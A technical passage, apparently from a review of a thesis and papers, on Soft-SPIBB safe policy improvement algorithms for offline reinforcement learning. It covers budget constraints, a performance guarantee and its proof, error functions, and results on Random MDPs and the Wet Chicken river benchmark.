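This happens in the earlier example where action b is worth 0.5 and action a leads to a second state that pays 1 or 0. From four uses of a, the Monte Carlo estimate of its value is 0.24, while M̂ gives 0.68. Approx-Soft-SPIBB would move probability from b to a, but the new condition forbids it.

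The condition can therefore block a real improvement. If the second state gives a reward of 1 with a true probability of 0.72, action a is better. But its average return falls below 0.5 in 31% of datasets with four uses of a, and in fewer than 1% of datasets with forty.

In other cases more data does not help, because the condition judges each action by what the baseline would do afterwards. In the earlier junction example, going right is worth 0.5, while going left is worth only 0.09 under the baseline, which rarely picks the good exit. Suppose the baseline goes left half the time, and there are enough data that the budget does not matter. The starting position then has these values:

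| Method | Probability of going left | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1-step version | 0 | 0.50 |
| Advantageous version, all rounds | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Soft-SPIBB without the condition | 1 | 0.90 |

The advantageous version learns to take the good exit, which makes going left worth 0.9. But it cannot go left more often than the baseline, because the observed returns for going left still average about 0.09. It does better than the 1-step version because its later rounds show that moving probability to the right would be a mistake.

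### A second running total

Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB uses the same greedy procedure as Approx-Soft-SPIBB, with the same order of donors and receivers. Besides the remaining budget E, it keeps a second total, B, which starts at zero in each state. For each donor d and receiver r, it does the following:

1. Compute b = Q_D(s,r) − Q_D(s,d), the change in the average Monte Carlo value per unit of probability moved.
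2. If b is zero or positive, choose the amount m as before, as the smaller of the donor's movable probability and E / (2e_r).
3. If b is negative, also limit m to B / |b|.
4. Move m from d to r, add b · m to B, and update E and the movable probability as before.

B always equals Σ_a Q_D(s,a) · (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)), the current policy's advantage over the baseline under the Monte Carlo values. B and this sum both start at zero, and each transfer changes both by b · m. The limit in step 3 keeps B from becoming negative, so the policy is advantageous after every transfer.

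The four-action state from the earlier sections shows the effect. The budget is again 0.6, and the Monte Carlo values are new:

| Action | Baseline | e_Q | Value in M̂ | Monte Carlo value | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| a3 | 0.10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| a4 | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

The procedure first tries to move probability from a1 to a3. This would lower the Monte Carlo average by 0.2 per unit, and B is still zero, so nothing moves. Next it moves all 0.45 of a1's probability to a2, which raises B to 0.45 and leaves 0.15 of the budget. Then a2 becomes the donor. Moving its probability to a3 lowers the Monte Carlo average by 1.2 per unit. B now allows a transfer of up to 0.375, but the remaining budget limits it to 0.075. After a few tiny transfers to a4, B ends at 0.34.

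The new policy's gain in M̂ is 0.56, compared with 0.81 for Approx-Soft-SPIBB without the condition. Most of this loss comes from the greedy procedure. Under the same condition, the exact linear program still gains 0.85, by moving 0.35 from a1 to a3 and 0.07 from a1 to a2. The transfer to a2 offsets the loss on the Monte Carlo values from the transfer to a3. The greedy procedure does not find this solution because it processes a3 first, before it has built up any B.

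Scholl's proof that the new algorithm also respects the budget relies on the limits in Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which can let the total go slightly over ε. One remedy is to recalculate the donor's limit before each transfer. Another is to measure the finished policy's error-weighted distance from the baseline in every state and use the largest distance as ε in the theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

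The corrected theorem covers every policy that satisfies the budget constraint with e_Q and is advantageous according to Q_D. If the returns behind each Q_D(s,a) are independent, then

Pr_D( V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εG_max / (1 − γ) for every state s ) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof starts from the earlier identity, in which the value gap V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) is the sum of the one-step gains in all states s′, each weighted by d^π(s′|s), the new policy's discounted visits. Replacing Q^π_b with Q_D + (Q^π_b − Q_D) splits the one-step gain in s′ into two parts:

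X(s′) = Σ_a (π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′)) · (Q^π_b(s′,a) − Q_D(s′,a))

Y(s′) = Σ_a (π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′)) · Q_D(s′,a)

X(s′) contains the estimation errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every error is at most e_Q · G_max in size. In that case

|X(s′)| ≤ Σ_a |π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′)| · e_Q(s′,a) · G_max ≤ εG_max

where the last step is the budget constraint. Y(s′) is the gain on the Monte Carlo values, and it is never negative because the policy is advantageous. The one-step gain in any state is therefore at least −εG_max. The discounted visits are never negative and add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total gap is at least −εG_max/(1 − γ). This completes the proof.

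Nadjahi and colleagues split the gap in the same way in 2019, but with the baseline's values in M̂ in place of Q_D.

The proof does not need Assumption 1, which was there to control how errors in M̂ spread from later pairs to earlier ones. An observed return already includes the rewards from all later turns, which come from the true process. For a given δ, the error bound for Q_D(s,a) therefore depends only on the number of returns for that pair. The visits d^π depend on the unknown transition probabilities, but the proof uses only the sum of the visits, which is always 1/(1 − γ).

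It also doesn't matter how the algorithm chose the policy. The only random event in the proof is whether the estimates of the baseline's action values all fall within their error bounds. The true values were fixed before anyone collected the data. If the estimates are all within their bounds, the inequality holds for every policy in the set at once, including one found by searching the same data. The search can be exact or greedy, and its model M̂ can be badly wrong. Errors in M̂ can lead to a poor choice within the set, but they cannot make the loss larger than the bound.

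For the same reason, the user may choose ε after looking at the data, or replace it with the distance measured for the finished policy. But the user has to fix δ in advance because the error bounds depend on it.

Scholl also gives a slightly stronger bound. A process that starts in s visits s at least once, at full weight, so d^π(s|s) is at least 1 and the proof can keep one copy of Y(s):

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εG_max / (1 − γ) + Y(s)

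In Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Y(s) is the final value of B for that state, so it needs no extra computation. With this term the right side can be positive, which would guarantee a real improvement. But the budget limits Y(s) to εG_max/e_min, where e_min is the smallest error among the actions in s. A positive bound therefore requires e_min < 1 − γ. With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, at least one action in the state would need about 7,200 independent returns.

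The theorem also holds if G_max is half the difference between the largest and smallest possible returns. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on this difference, and adding a constant to all the values in a state does not change X or Y. On the simplified river, where returns lie between 0 and 10, this reduces G_max from 10 to 5 and halves the bound.

### Returns that overlap

The theorem requires independent returns, but returns from repeated visits to the same state-action pair in one trajectory overlap. In Scholl's extreme example, a pair occurs n times in a row, and each return has a correlation of γ with the next. The error function counts these returns as n independent samples, although they contain far less information.

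For tasks with episodes, Scholl's solution is to use at most one return per episode for each pair. Choosing the return from the last visit can bias the estimate. In the earlier example of a machine that gives a reward of 1 each turn until it breaks down, that return is always 1, because the machine breaks down right after the last visit, but the true value is 1.82. Using the first visit avoids this bias because the choice depends only on what happened before the return began.

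Counting only first visits changes N in the error function to the number of trajectories that contain the state-action pair. If a pair occurs 240 times in the data but in only 60 trajectories, N falls from 240 to 60 and e_Q doubles. The same budget then allows only half as much probability to be shifted between two such actions. M̂ can still be estimated from all 240 transitions, because the proof holds for any M̂.

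This approach does not work for a task that never ends, because the whole record may be one trajectory, which would give every pair just one return. On the river, with δ = 0.05, a single return gives an e_Q of 3.2, which is too large to be informative.

For such tasks, Scholl proposes spacing out the returns. The program goes through the visits to a pair in order and keeps a return only if γ^h ≤ c, where h is the number of turns since the last kept return and c is the largest correlation the user accepts. With γ = 0.95 and c = 0.01, kept returns must be at least 90 turns apart, so a record of 10,000 turns provides at most 112 per pair.

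Common pairs lose the most data. In the earlier river record of 10,000 turns, with γ = 0.9, the required gap is 44 turns. Paddling at the edge goes from 7,168 visits to about 225 returns, which makes its e_Q 5.6 times as large. Paddling upstream goes from 204 visits to about 100 returns, which makes its e_Q only about 1.4 times as large.

Scholl suggests spacing only for users who want the theorem to apply, because spacing discards information that is scarce in offline learning. Even with spacing, the returns are only approximately independent, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. He mentions that inequalities that allow for dependent samples, or returns that are independent but slightly biased, might solve this problem.

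A rough calculation suggests that the biased returns would work well. If each return stops after 90 turns and the next starts only after that, no two returns share a reward. At γ = 0.95, stopping early changes the expected return by at most 0.01 · G_max, so adding 0.01 to e_Q covers the bias. The number of returns in the record is random because it depends on how soon the process comes back to the pair. Making the bound hold for every count from 1 to 112 accounts for this and raises e_Q by about 23% in the 50-state problem with δ = 0.05.

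### An error function that uses the variance

The proof works with any error function that bounds the errors in Q_D. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of returns and their possible range. If the returns after a pair are nearly always the same, far fewer of them are enough for an accurate average. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave a bound that takes this into account through the variance of the sample itself. From it, Scholl and colleagues derive the error function

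e_B(s,a) = 2 · ( √( 2v · L / N ) + 7L / (3(N − 1)) ), with L = log(4|S||A| / δ)

Here v is the sample variance of the returns after dividing them by 2G_max. The first term shrinks as one over the square root of the count, as e_Q does, but it is small when the returns vary little. The second term does not depend on the variance and shrinks roughly as one over the count.

The table compares the two error functions for a pair whose returns have a standard deviation of a tenth of G_max. The problem has 50 states and 4 actions, and δ is 0.05.

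| Independent returns | e_Q (Hoeffding) | e_B (Maurer and Pontil) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 5.16 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

With 10 returns, e_B is almost four times as large as e_Q and is above 2, so it provides no information. The two are equal at about 144 returns. With 10,000 returns, e_B is less than a quarter of e_Q, so the same budget allows more than four times as much change between actions like this one. e_B has no such advantage for pairs with highly variable returns. If the return is either G_max or −G_max with equal chance, v is about 0.25, its highest possible expected value, and e_B stays slightly larger than e_Q however many returns there are.

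A practical drawback of e_B is that calculating v requires G_max. An algorithm that uses e_Q can run without G_max, although the user still needs it to work out the guaranteed loss. Scholl considers three ways to deal with an unknown G_max. One is to estimate it from the observed returns, which may be accurate with enough data, but the theorem then no longer strictly applies. Another is to use half the difference between the largest and smallest observed returns. This never exceeds G_max, so it can only make v and e_B too large, and the theorem still holds.

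The third way is to replace G_max with R_max/(1 − γ) everywhere, including in the theorem. This number is often known in advance, but it can be far too large, as in the 2019 benchmark, where it is 20 instead of 1. The variance-based bound suffers less from this than Hoeffding's. Multiplying e_B by G_max gives the error in units of return:

e_B · G_max = √( 2 · Var(G) · L / N ) + 14L · G_max / (3(N − 1))

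Var(G) is the sample variance of the original returns. G_max now appears only in the second term. For the pair in the table, with 10,000 returns and a true G_max of 1, setting G_max to 20 raises this bound from 0.009 to 0.095 and Hoeffding's bound from 0.042 to 0.85.

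## Charging only for added probability

Scholl's thesis also contains a variant that gives up on a proof and relaxes the budget constraint instead. Scholl called it Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, and Scholl and colleagues published it in 2022. It permits a policy π if, in every state s,

Σ_a e(s,a) · max(0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) ≤ ε

An action contributes to this sum only if the new policy takes it more often than the baseline does. Moving probability m from action i to action j therefore adds m · e_j to the sum, whereas under the original two-sided rule it adds m · (e_i + e_j).

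The idea comes from Π_≤b-SPIBB, which may take an uncertain action less often than the baseline but not more often. Laroche and colleagues wanted to "cut off bad performing actions even when their estimate is imprecise". Π_≤b-SPIBB is a special case of the one-sided rule, with an infinite error for every pair below the cutoff and an error of ε for every other pair. The probability added in a state totals at most 1, so changes among the well-sampled actions never exceed the budget.

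### Changes to the greedy procedure

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB takes donors and receivers in the same order as Approx-Soft-SPIBB. Scholl's pseudo-code changes three lines:

1. The movable probability is everything the donor has, π(d|s). The limit E / (2e_d) disappears.
2. A receiver can take up to E / e_r, where the old limit was E / (2e_r).
3. After a transfer of m, the remaining budget E falls by m · e_r, where it used to fall by m · (e_d + e_r).

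These changes also fix two faults in the original procedure. Its ranking of receivers left out the budget used by taking probability from the donor, an amount that is now zero. It could also exceed the budget, which is now impossible because no transfer uses more than E.

In the four-action state from the earlier sections, the baseline is (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05), the estimated values are 1, 2, 3.2 and 4, and the errors are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. With ε = 0.6, the best first move is still to shift probability from a1 to a3. Each unit of probability shifted gains 2.2 in estimated value and now uses 1 unit of the budget instead of 1.5, so all 0.45 of a1's probability can move. The remaining 0.15 of the budget allows 0.15 to move from a2 to a3.

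The exact solution is (0, 0.25, 0.70, 0.05). It raises the average estimated value from 1.77 to 2.94, a gain of 1.17, compared with 0.88 under the two-sided rule. The greedy procedure makes the same two transfers and so finds the exact solution. With larger budgets it falls behind:

| Budget | Two-sided, exact | One-sided, exact | One-sided, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
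| 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1.2 | 1.41 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| 1.9 | 1.97 | 2.23 | 1.89 |

A budget of 1.9 is enough to put all the probability on a4. The greedy procedure again moves the probability of a1 and a2 to a3 first, so it uses budget twice for whatever probability ends up on a4.

### Why equal budgets are not equally strict

In each state, the total probability added to actions equals the total removed. If all the actions have the same error, the one-sided sum is half the two-sided sum, so a one-sided budget of 1 allows the same policies as a two-sided budget of 2. Comparing the two rules at the same ε would therefore mostly show the effect of giving the one-sided rule a larger effective budget.

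Scholl and colleagues tuned ε separately for each algorithm and chose half as large a budget for the one-sided rule, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, as for Approx-Soft-SPIBB. The values were 1 and 2 on the randomly generated problems, and 0.5 and 1 on Wet Chicken. A coarse search may partly explain the ratio of exactly two, since the plots in Scholl's thesis for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB compare only six values of ε.

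With half the budget, the one-sided rule allows up to ε / (2e_j) of probability to move from action i to action j, while the two-sided rule with the full budget allows up to ε / (e_i + e_j). The one-sided limit is higher if j has the smaller error and lower if i does.

In the four-action state, a two-sided budget of 0.6 allows at most 0.24 to move between a1 and a4 in either direction, provided the action losing probability has that much. A one-sided budget of 0.3 allows only 0.15 to move from a1 to the rarely sampled a4, but up to 0.60 to move back. With tuned budgets, the heuristic therefore allows less probability to be added to poorly sampled actions than Approx-Soft-SPIBB does, and more to be removed from them.

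### Why the rule tends to help

Suppose the three samples of a4 had given it an estimated value of 0 instead of 4. With a budget of 0.6, the exact two-sided solution still takes a4 one time in twenty, because moving probability from a1 to a3 gains more per unit of budget than moving it from a4 to a3. The move from a4 would gain 3.2 per unit of probability but use 3 units of budget. The one-sided rule drops a4 using only 0.05 of the budget, which leaves enough to move all of a1's probability and some of a2's. It gains 1.27, compared with 0.88 for the two-sided solution.

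The estimate for a4 rests on only three samples in both versions of the example. One reason to trust it more when it is low is that a competent baseline usually avoids an action for good cause, and a low estimate is consistent with that choice, while a high one conflicts with it. The same reasoning motivated the λe variants in the 2018 workshop paper.

As a rough example, suppose a good action succeeds 80% of the time and a bad one 30%, and that 10% of the actions a baseline rarely takes are good. A rarely taken action that failed both times it was tried has only a 0.9% chance of being good, so dropping it is almost certainly right. One that succeeded both times has a 44% chance of being good, so adding probability to it is more likely than not a mistake.

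If half of the rarely sampled actions were good, these chances would be 7.5% and 88%. Low estimates would then be no more reliable than high ones. This fits Laroche and colleagues' finding that Π_≤b-SPIBB lost its advantage over Π_b-SPIBB when a random policy collected the data.

Adding probability to an action the baseline rarely takes can also do more harm than removing it. If the baseline takes an action 5% of the time, dropping it changes at most 5% of the decisions in that state, while adding probability to it can change up to the other 95%.

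The two rules also differ in how they treat actions that never appear in the data. The error of these actions is infinite, so the two-sided rule keeps them at the baseline's probability. In Scholl's pseudo-code for the one-sided rule, such an action can't gain probability, but it can lose all of it. Whether it does depends on the value the program assigns to an action without data. If that value is 0, the procedure will tend to drop the action, because no reward is negative in either benchmark and 0 is therefore the lowest possible value.

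A similar change helped another algorithm, DUIPI, which lowers each estimated value according to its estimated variance. Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI performed much better when they set the probability of unseen actions to zero wherever possible. But the original DUIPI could choose unseen actions more often than the baseline did, so some of the improvement may have come from preventing that.

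### Where the proof breaks

The proof for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB limits the effect of estimation errors on the one-step gain in each state:

Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| · e_Q(s,a) · G_max ≤ εG_max

The last step applies the two-sided constraint. Under the one-sided rule, ε limits only the part of the sum that comes from added probability. The part from removed probability, Σ_a max(0, π_b(a|s) − π(a|s)) · e_Q(s,a) · G_max, can be much larger.

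Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB also doesn't require its policy to be advantageous on the Monte Carlo values, a condition the proof needs. Scholl points out that the change gives up no guarantee, because Approx-Soft-SPIBB already had none.

Adding the advantage condition would not be enough to restore the theorem, as a small example shows. Each episode consists of one decision. The common action always gives 40 points. The rare action gives 100 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 80. The baseline takes the rare action 2% of the time, so its expected value is 40.8 points. The data contain 100 episodes.

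Suppose the rare action appears twice and gives no reward either time. Its estimated value is 0, so the common action looks better. With δ = 0.05, and counting the end of the episode as a second state, e_Q is 0.32 for the common action and 2.25 for the rare one. Under the one-sided rule, dropping the rare action uses 0.02 · 0.32 = 0.0064 of the budget, so a budget of 0.007 allows it. The new policy is worth 40 points, a loss of 0.8.

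A one-sided version of the theorem would be false. There are no later rewards, so γ can be zero, and this version would limit the loss to εG_max = 0.007 · 100 = 0.7 points in at least 95% of datasets. But in nearly 9% of datasets, the rare action appears with an average below 40, which leads to the loss of 0.8 points. The policy is advantageous in all of these datasets, because the Monte Carlo estimate and M̂ agree when there is only one decision.

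The two-sided rule counts the same change as 0.02 · (0.32 + 2.25) = 0.051 against the budget. With a budget of 0.007, it would allow only about a seventh of the change, for a loss of 0.11 points. At the tuned budgets of 0.5 to 2, however, either rule would let the policy drop the rare action completely. At those budgets, the two-sided rule protects a rare action only if other changes in the same state use up most of the budget.

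The loss in this example is small because the baseline seldom takes the rare action, but small losses add up when the same decision recurs. Suppose waiting earns a reward of 0.01 per turn, and leaving ends the episode with a reward of 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. The baseline leaves one turn in ten. With γ = 0.95, its value is 0.61. If the data contain two departures, there is a 4% chance that neither earned a reward. Waiting then looks better, but a policy that never leaves has a value of only 0.20. The loss per decision is just 0.02, but it accumulates over 20 discounted turns.

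Such a mistake can also become permanent if the new policy collects the next dataset. An action with zero probability produces no more samples, so if the next round of training uses only the new data, the action's error is infinite and the algorithm can never bring it back. Laroche and colleagues noted that Π_≤b-SPIBB may lose its advantage when data is collected in repeated rounds, since it may be better to keep trying the uncertain actions.

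The corrected theorem still gives a guarantee for a policy found under the one-sided rule if the policy is advantageous on the Monte Carlo values, but the policy's two-sided distance from the baseline replaces ε. For the solution (0, 0.25, 0.70, 0.05), that distance is 0.9 instead of 0.6, so the guaranteed limit on the loss is 50% higher. The user can calculate the distance only after training. It is infinite if the policy has dropped an unseen action, unless the error function caps the error of such actions at 2.

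## Results on small finite problems

No Soft-SPIBB variant has a useful guarantee at the budgets that work best in practice, so the argument for using one depends on experiments. Three sets of tests cover small finite problems: a gridworld from 2018, randomly generated problems from 2019, and Scholl's tests from 2021 and 2022, which add the Wet Chicken river problem. These problems are small enough to calculate the true value of any policy, so every run gets an exact score.

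### The 2018 gridworld

The first tests used a 5×5 gridworld from earlier work on SPIBB, where one move in four doesn't go in the intended direction. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns 100 points for reaching the top right corner. It loses 10 points each time it hits a wall. The baseline is a softened version of the optimal policy, so it usually picks the better actions.

Nadjahi and colleagues ran each algorithm more than 8,000 times, on datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They set δ to 1 and published curves for ε = 0.05, 2 and 5. Their 2018 paper writes the budget as 2ε, so these values correspond to budgets of 0.1, 4 and 10 in the 2019 inequality.

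With ε = 0.05, all four Soft-SPIBB algorithms were safe. Their average over the worst 1% of runs was never more than 2 points below the baseline, and with 10,000 trajectories it was at least 20 points above. Π_b-SPIBB did no better than the baseline, because the cutoff matched to this ε was above 23,500 samples, which kept every action at its baseline probability. The comparison is lopsided because with e_Q, the error function that Soft-SPIBB used, the same ε corresponds to a cutoff of about 4,200, and SPIBB users normally set it far lower still. The 20-point gain over the baseline therefore doesn't measure an advantage over SPIBB as it is normally run.

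With ε = 2, the Soft-SPIBB algorithms were still safe and did best on small datasets, on average and in the worst runs. On larger datasets, Π_b-SPIBB overtook all of them except sort-Q-λe, which also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and stayed ahead of Π_b-SPIBB or within a point of it. Nadjahi and colleagues explain that more data loosens the constraint, which lets the policy favour rare actions with high estimates, and under a near-optimal baseline the rare actions are mostly bad. This explanation fits the gridworld, where a budget of 4 is enough to move all the probability from an action with 20 samples to an action with one.

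With ε = 5, the algorithms were unsafe. Moving all the probability from one action to another, when each has one sample, uses 6.5 of the budget, so a budget of 10 rules out only changes to unseen actions. The simplest variant, max-Q, behaved like plain optimisation on M̂. The penalised sort-Q-λe did best, with its worst runs less than 10 points below the baseline.

### Random problems with a second goal

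For the 2019 paper, Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the single gridworld with the Random MDPs benchmark, which generates a new problem with 50 states and 4 actions for every run. The goal is the state that is hardest to reach under optimal play. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a good policy gets there quickly.

The generator also builds baselines with target performances from 0.1 to 0.9, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an optimal one. It computes the optimal action values, turns them into a softened policy that performs better than the target, and then lowers the probability of the best action in randomly chosen states until performance falls to the target.

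After building the baseline, the generator turns another random state into a second goal, also worth 1. The baseline was not designed to reach this second goal, which is at least as easy to reach as the first. The program then records 10 to 2,000 trajectories of the baseline in the changed problem and trains every algorithm on them. The authors repeated this process 100,000 times. They scored each policy so that 0 means equal to the baseline and 1 means optimal.

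The second goal favours methods that can change the policy even where samples are few. The baseline sometimes reaches this goal by chance, so the data contain a few samples of the actions that lead there. An algorithm that copies the baseline wherever samples are few can make little use of them, because it cannot shift probability towards those actions. Nadjahi and colleagues say they added the goal to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB but still safe.

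Leaving the problem unchanged also makes methods that stay close to the baseline look better than they are. Scholl points out that the baseline is built from the optimal policy, so an algorithm that took the most frequent action in each state could often recover the optimal policy without learning anything from the rewards. The 2018 gridworld had this bias, and there the hard cutoff beat most of the soft variants on large datasets.

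Scholl also replaced the second goal with a trap that gives a reward of −1 and got extremely similar results, so the ranking doesn't depend on having a new goal to find. But in both versions the baseline is out of date, so departing from it helps. The results are weaker evidence about cases where the baseline already suits its environment.

### The 2019 results

The main comparison used the strongest baseline (0.9) and a budget of 2. It included two older methods, both of which did poorly. The first, high confidence policy improvement, mixes a newly trained policy with the baseline and returns the mixture only if a statistical test predicts an improvement. The second, Robust MDPs, chooses the policy with the highest worst-case performance over all plausible models.

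RaMDP, which reduces the estimated reward of rarely sampled actions, and plain optimisation on M̂ performed best on average, followed by Soft-SPIBB and then SPIBB. In the worst 1% of runs, RaMDP and plain optimisation fell below the baseline, while the SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB algorithms did not. Approx-Soft-SPIBB beat both versions of SPIBB in these runs as well. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, which shares two authors with the 2019 paper, later described the average results as a tie between RaMDP and the two SPIBB families, a more favourable account of those families than the 2019 paper gives.

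Nadjahi and colleagues chose SPIBB's cutoff of 10 from tests on problems without the second goal, where caution helps more. This could have put SPIBB at a disadvantage, but it probably made little difference, because Scholl later searched for the best cutoff on problems with the second goal and also found 10.

The worst 0.1% of runs, an even smaller tail, show where Approx-Soft-SPIBB becomes unsafe. With ε = 2, it fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was the strongest tested and the dataset had fewer than 20 trajectories. RaMDP was unsafe in a much wider range of settings, wherever the baseline was strong and the dataset small.

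The best value of ε was between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much average performance the user would give up for safety. Results changed gradually with ε in and around this range, whereas RaMDP had a sharp threshold in its penalty weight. At 0.0035 and above, the learned policy no longer led toward the goal, because the penalties along the way outweighed the reward.

The 1-step version of Approx-Soft-SPIBB, whose policies were supposed to have the stronger guarantee, was no safer than the full algorithm and did worse on larger datasets. In the worst 1% of runs in Scholl's later test on the random problems, it was the weakest of the whole SPIBB family and the only member that stayed at or below the baseline at every dataset size.

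### Three methods that penalise uncertain values

Scholl's 2021 thesis and the two 2022 papers compare the Soft-SPIBB variants with three methods that lower the value of uncertain actions instead of restricting the choice of policy.

RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP) goes back to Petrik and colleagues. It replaces the estimated reward with

R̂(s,a) − w / √N(s,a)

and then runs ordinary policy iteration. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 0.05, an action with one sample loses 0.05 of reward each time the policy takes it, and an action with 25 samples loses 0.01.

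DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration; Schneegass et al., 2010) estimates the uncertainty of each action value by propagating errors in the estimated transitions and rewards through the value computation, ignoring correlations between state-action pairs. It then subtracts ξ estimated standard deviations from each value. The results below are for Scholl's modified version, which avoids unseen actions.

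R-MIN is Scholl's inversion of R-MAX, an exploration method that assigns the highest possible value to rarely tried actions so that the agent will try them. R-MIN instead assigns the lowest possible value to every state-action pair with at most N_∧ samples. It does this in every round of evaluation, so actions that lead to these pairs lose value too.

Scholl tried several settings for each method on each benchmark and kept the one that performed best. These are the choices in the thesis, and Scholl and colleagues list the same ones for the methods that they kept:

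| Method | Setting | Random MDPs | Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB | cutoff N_∧ | 10 | 7 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget ε | 2 | 1 |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget ε | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget ε | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1-step Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget ε | 1 | 0.2 |
| RaMDP | penalty weight w | 0.05 | 2 |
| DUIPI | standard deviations ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| R-MIN | cutoff N_∧ | 3 | 3 |

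All the Soft-SPIBB variants used e_Q with δ = 1. On the random problems, the tuned budget of 2 allows all the probability to move from one action to another once each has 12 samples. This is close to the tuned cutoff of 10, so the two methods differ mainly in what they allow below and above that point. On the river, a budget of 1 allows a complete move only once each action has 45 samples, while the cutoff is 7.

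Two of the entries are puzzling. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB on the random problems, the text of the thesis argues for ε = 1, but the table in its appendix and both papers list 2. The thesis rejects budgets of 2 and 5 because they too often performed worse than the baseline with 10 or 20 trajectories. RaMDP's weight of 0.05 is also puzzling, because it is 14 times the threshold at which Nadjahi and colleagues found that its policy stopped heading to the goal. Perhaps the two programs scale the penalty differently.

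According to the thesis, an ill-conditioned matrix in the linear program caused the numerical issues that kept the exact algorithms out of these tests, the problem occurred with every solver, and the exact versions took about ten times as long as the other algorithms.

### The Wet Chicken river

The river in the first section was a smaller version of this benchmark, which Hans and Udluft used in 2009. The full version has 25 positions, with x from 0 to 4 along the river and y from 0 to 4 across it. The waterfall is at x = 5, the reward is at most 4 per turn, and the boat restarts at (0, 0).

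The current carries the boat 0.6y towards the waterfall each turn. Turbulence adds a random shift of up to 3.5 − 0.6y in either direction. The water therefore gets faster and steadier from one bank to the other. The boatman can drift, paddle back by one or two positions, or move one lane left or right. The program adds up these movements and rounds to the nearest position.

At the middle of the river, (2, 2), the current is 1.2 and the turbulence is up to 2.3. A boat that drifts from there goes over the waterfall 22% of the time, while one that paddles back with full power never does. Scholl's baseline therefore heads for (2, 2) and paddles back once there, but picks a random action on one turn in ten. Without that randomness, the data would contain only one action per state. Even with it, each of the four other actions is taken only 2% of the time at (2, 2).

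The optimal policy does the same at (3, 3). There the current is stronger but the turbulence is weaker, so paddling back is just as safe and leaves the boat at x = 2.8 on average instead of 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, the baseline is worth 29.8, the optimal policy 43.1, and a policy that picks actions at random 20.7.

Scholl considers this a more realistic test because the baseline comes from a plausible rule of thumb rather than the optimal policy. Mistakes also do more harm. He sampled a million random policies that always take the same action in a given state. On the river, their values ranged from about 3 to almost 42, with most near the low end. On a random problem, the values formed a symmetrical bell curve, so good policies were as common as bad ones.

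### Rankings on both benchmarks

Scholl ran each algorithm 10,000 times per setting, so the worst 1% consists of 100 runs. On the random problems he used the strongest baseline (0.9). The results are curves without tables of values, but the text describes the order:

| Method | Random MDPs, mean | Random MDPs, worst 1% | Wet Chicken, mean | Wet Chicken, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | just behind the leaders | best of its family | best of its family | best |
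| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | middle | close behind | good | close behind |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | slightly lower | close behind | good | close behind |
| Π_≤b-SPIBB and Π_b-SPIBB | low | safe, but behind the soft versions | good | behind the soft versions |
| RaMDP | best, with DUIPI | poor, mainly on small datasets | best | poor |
| DUIPI | best, with RaMDP | poor below 100 trajectories, then best | among the worst | competitive |
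| R-MIN | poor at first, then catches up | poor on small datasets | very poor at first, then much better | poor |
| Plain optimisation | just behind the leaders | worst | among the worst | too low for the plot |

The averages are precise enough that every visible difference between the curves is real. The worst-run figures are less certain. On the river, their standard error is as high as 0.7 for plain optimisation and the penalising methods, but almost always below 0.2 for the SPIBB family. The gap between the two groups is therefore reliable, but the order of Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is uncertain, and the thesis and the longer 2022 paper report different orders for the worst runs on the river.

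The provable algorithm's advantage condition blocked a large improvement in the junction example, but it reduced average performance only slightly on these benchmarks.

The evidence for ranking Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB first is stronger, since it leads its family on both measures and both benchmarks. But both baselines were competent, and its advantage may depend on that, as the advantage of Π_≤b-SPIBB did.

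Scholl also ran the Soft-SPIBB variants with the variance-based error function e_B, after retuning ε. On the random problems, e_B made the averages worse and had no clear effect on the worst runs, except that it helped the 1-step version. The datasets were probably too small for e_B to be tighter than the other error function.

### Why the mean and the worst runs disagree

Scholl and colleagues conclude from these results that methods penalising uncertain values tend to perform better on average, while methods restricting the policy tend to perform better in the worst runs.

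The likely reason is that, when data is scarce, a restricted policy stays near the baseline, so it performs decently from the start and cannot do much worse than the baseline. Nothing keeps a penalising method's policy near the baseline. With ten trajectories, R-MIN gives the lowest value to most state-action pairs, so its choice between them is close to arbitrary. RaMDP still ranks the actions, but a few lucky samples can distort its estimates, and it may put all the probability in a state on the top-ranked action.

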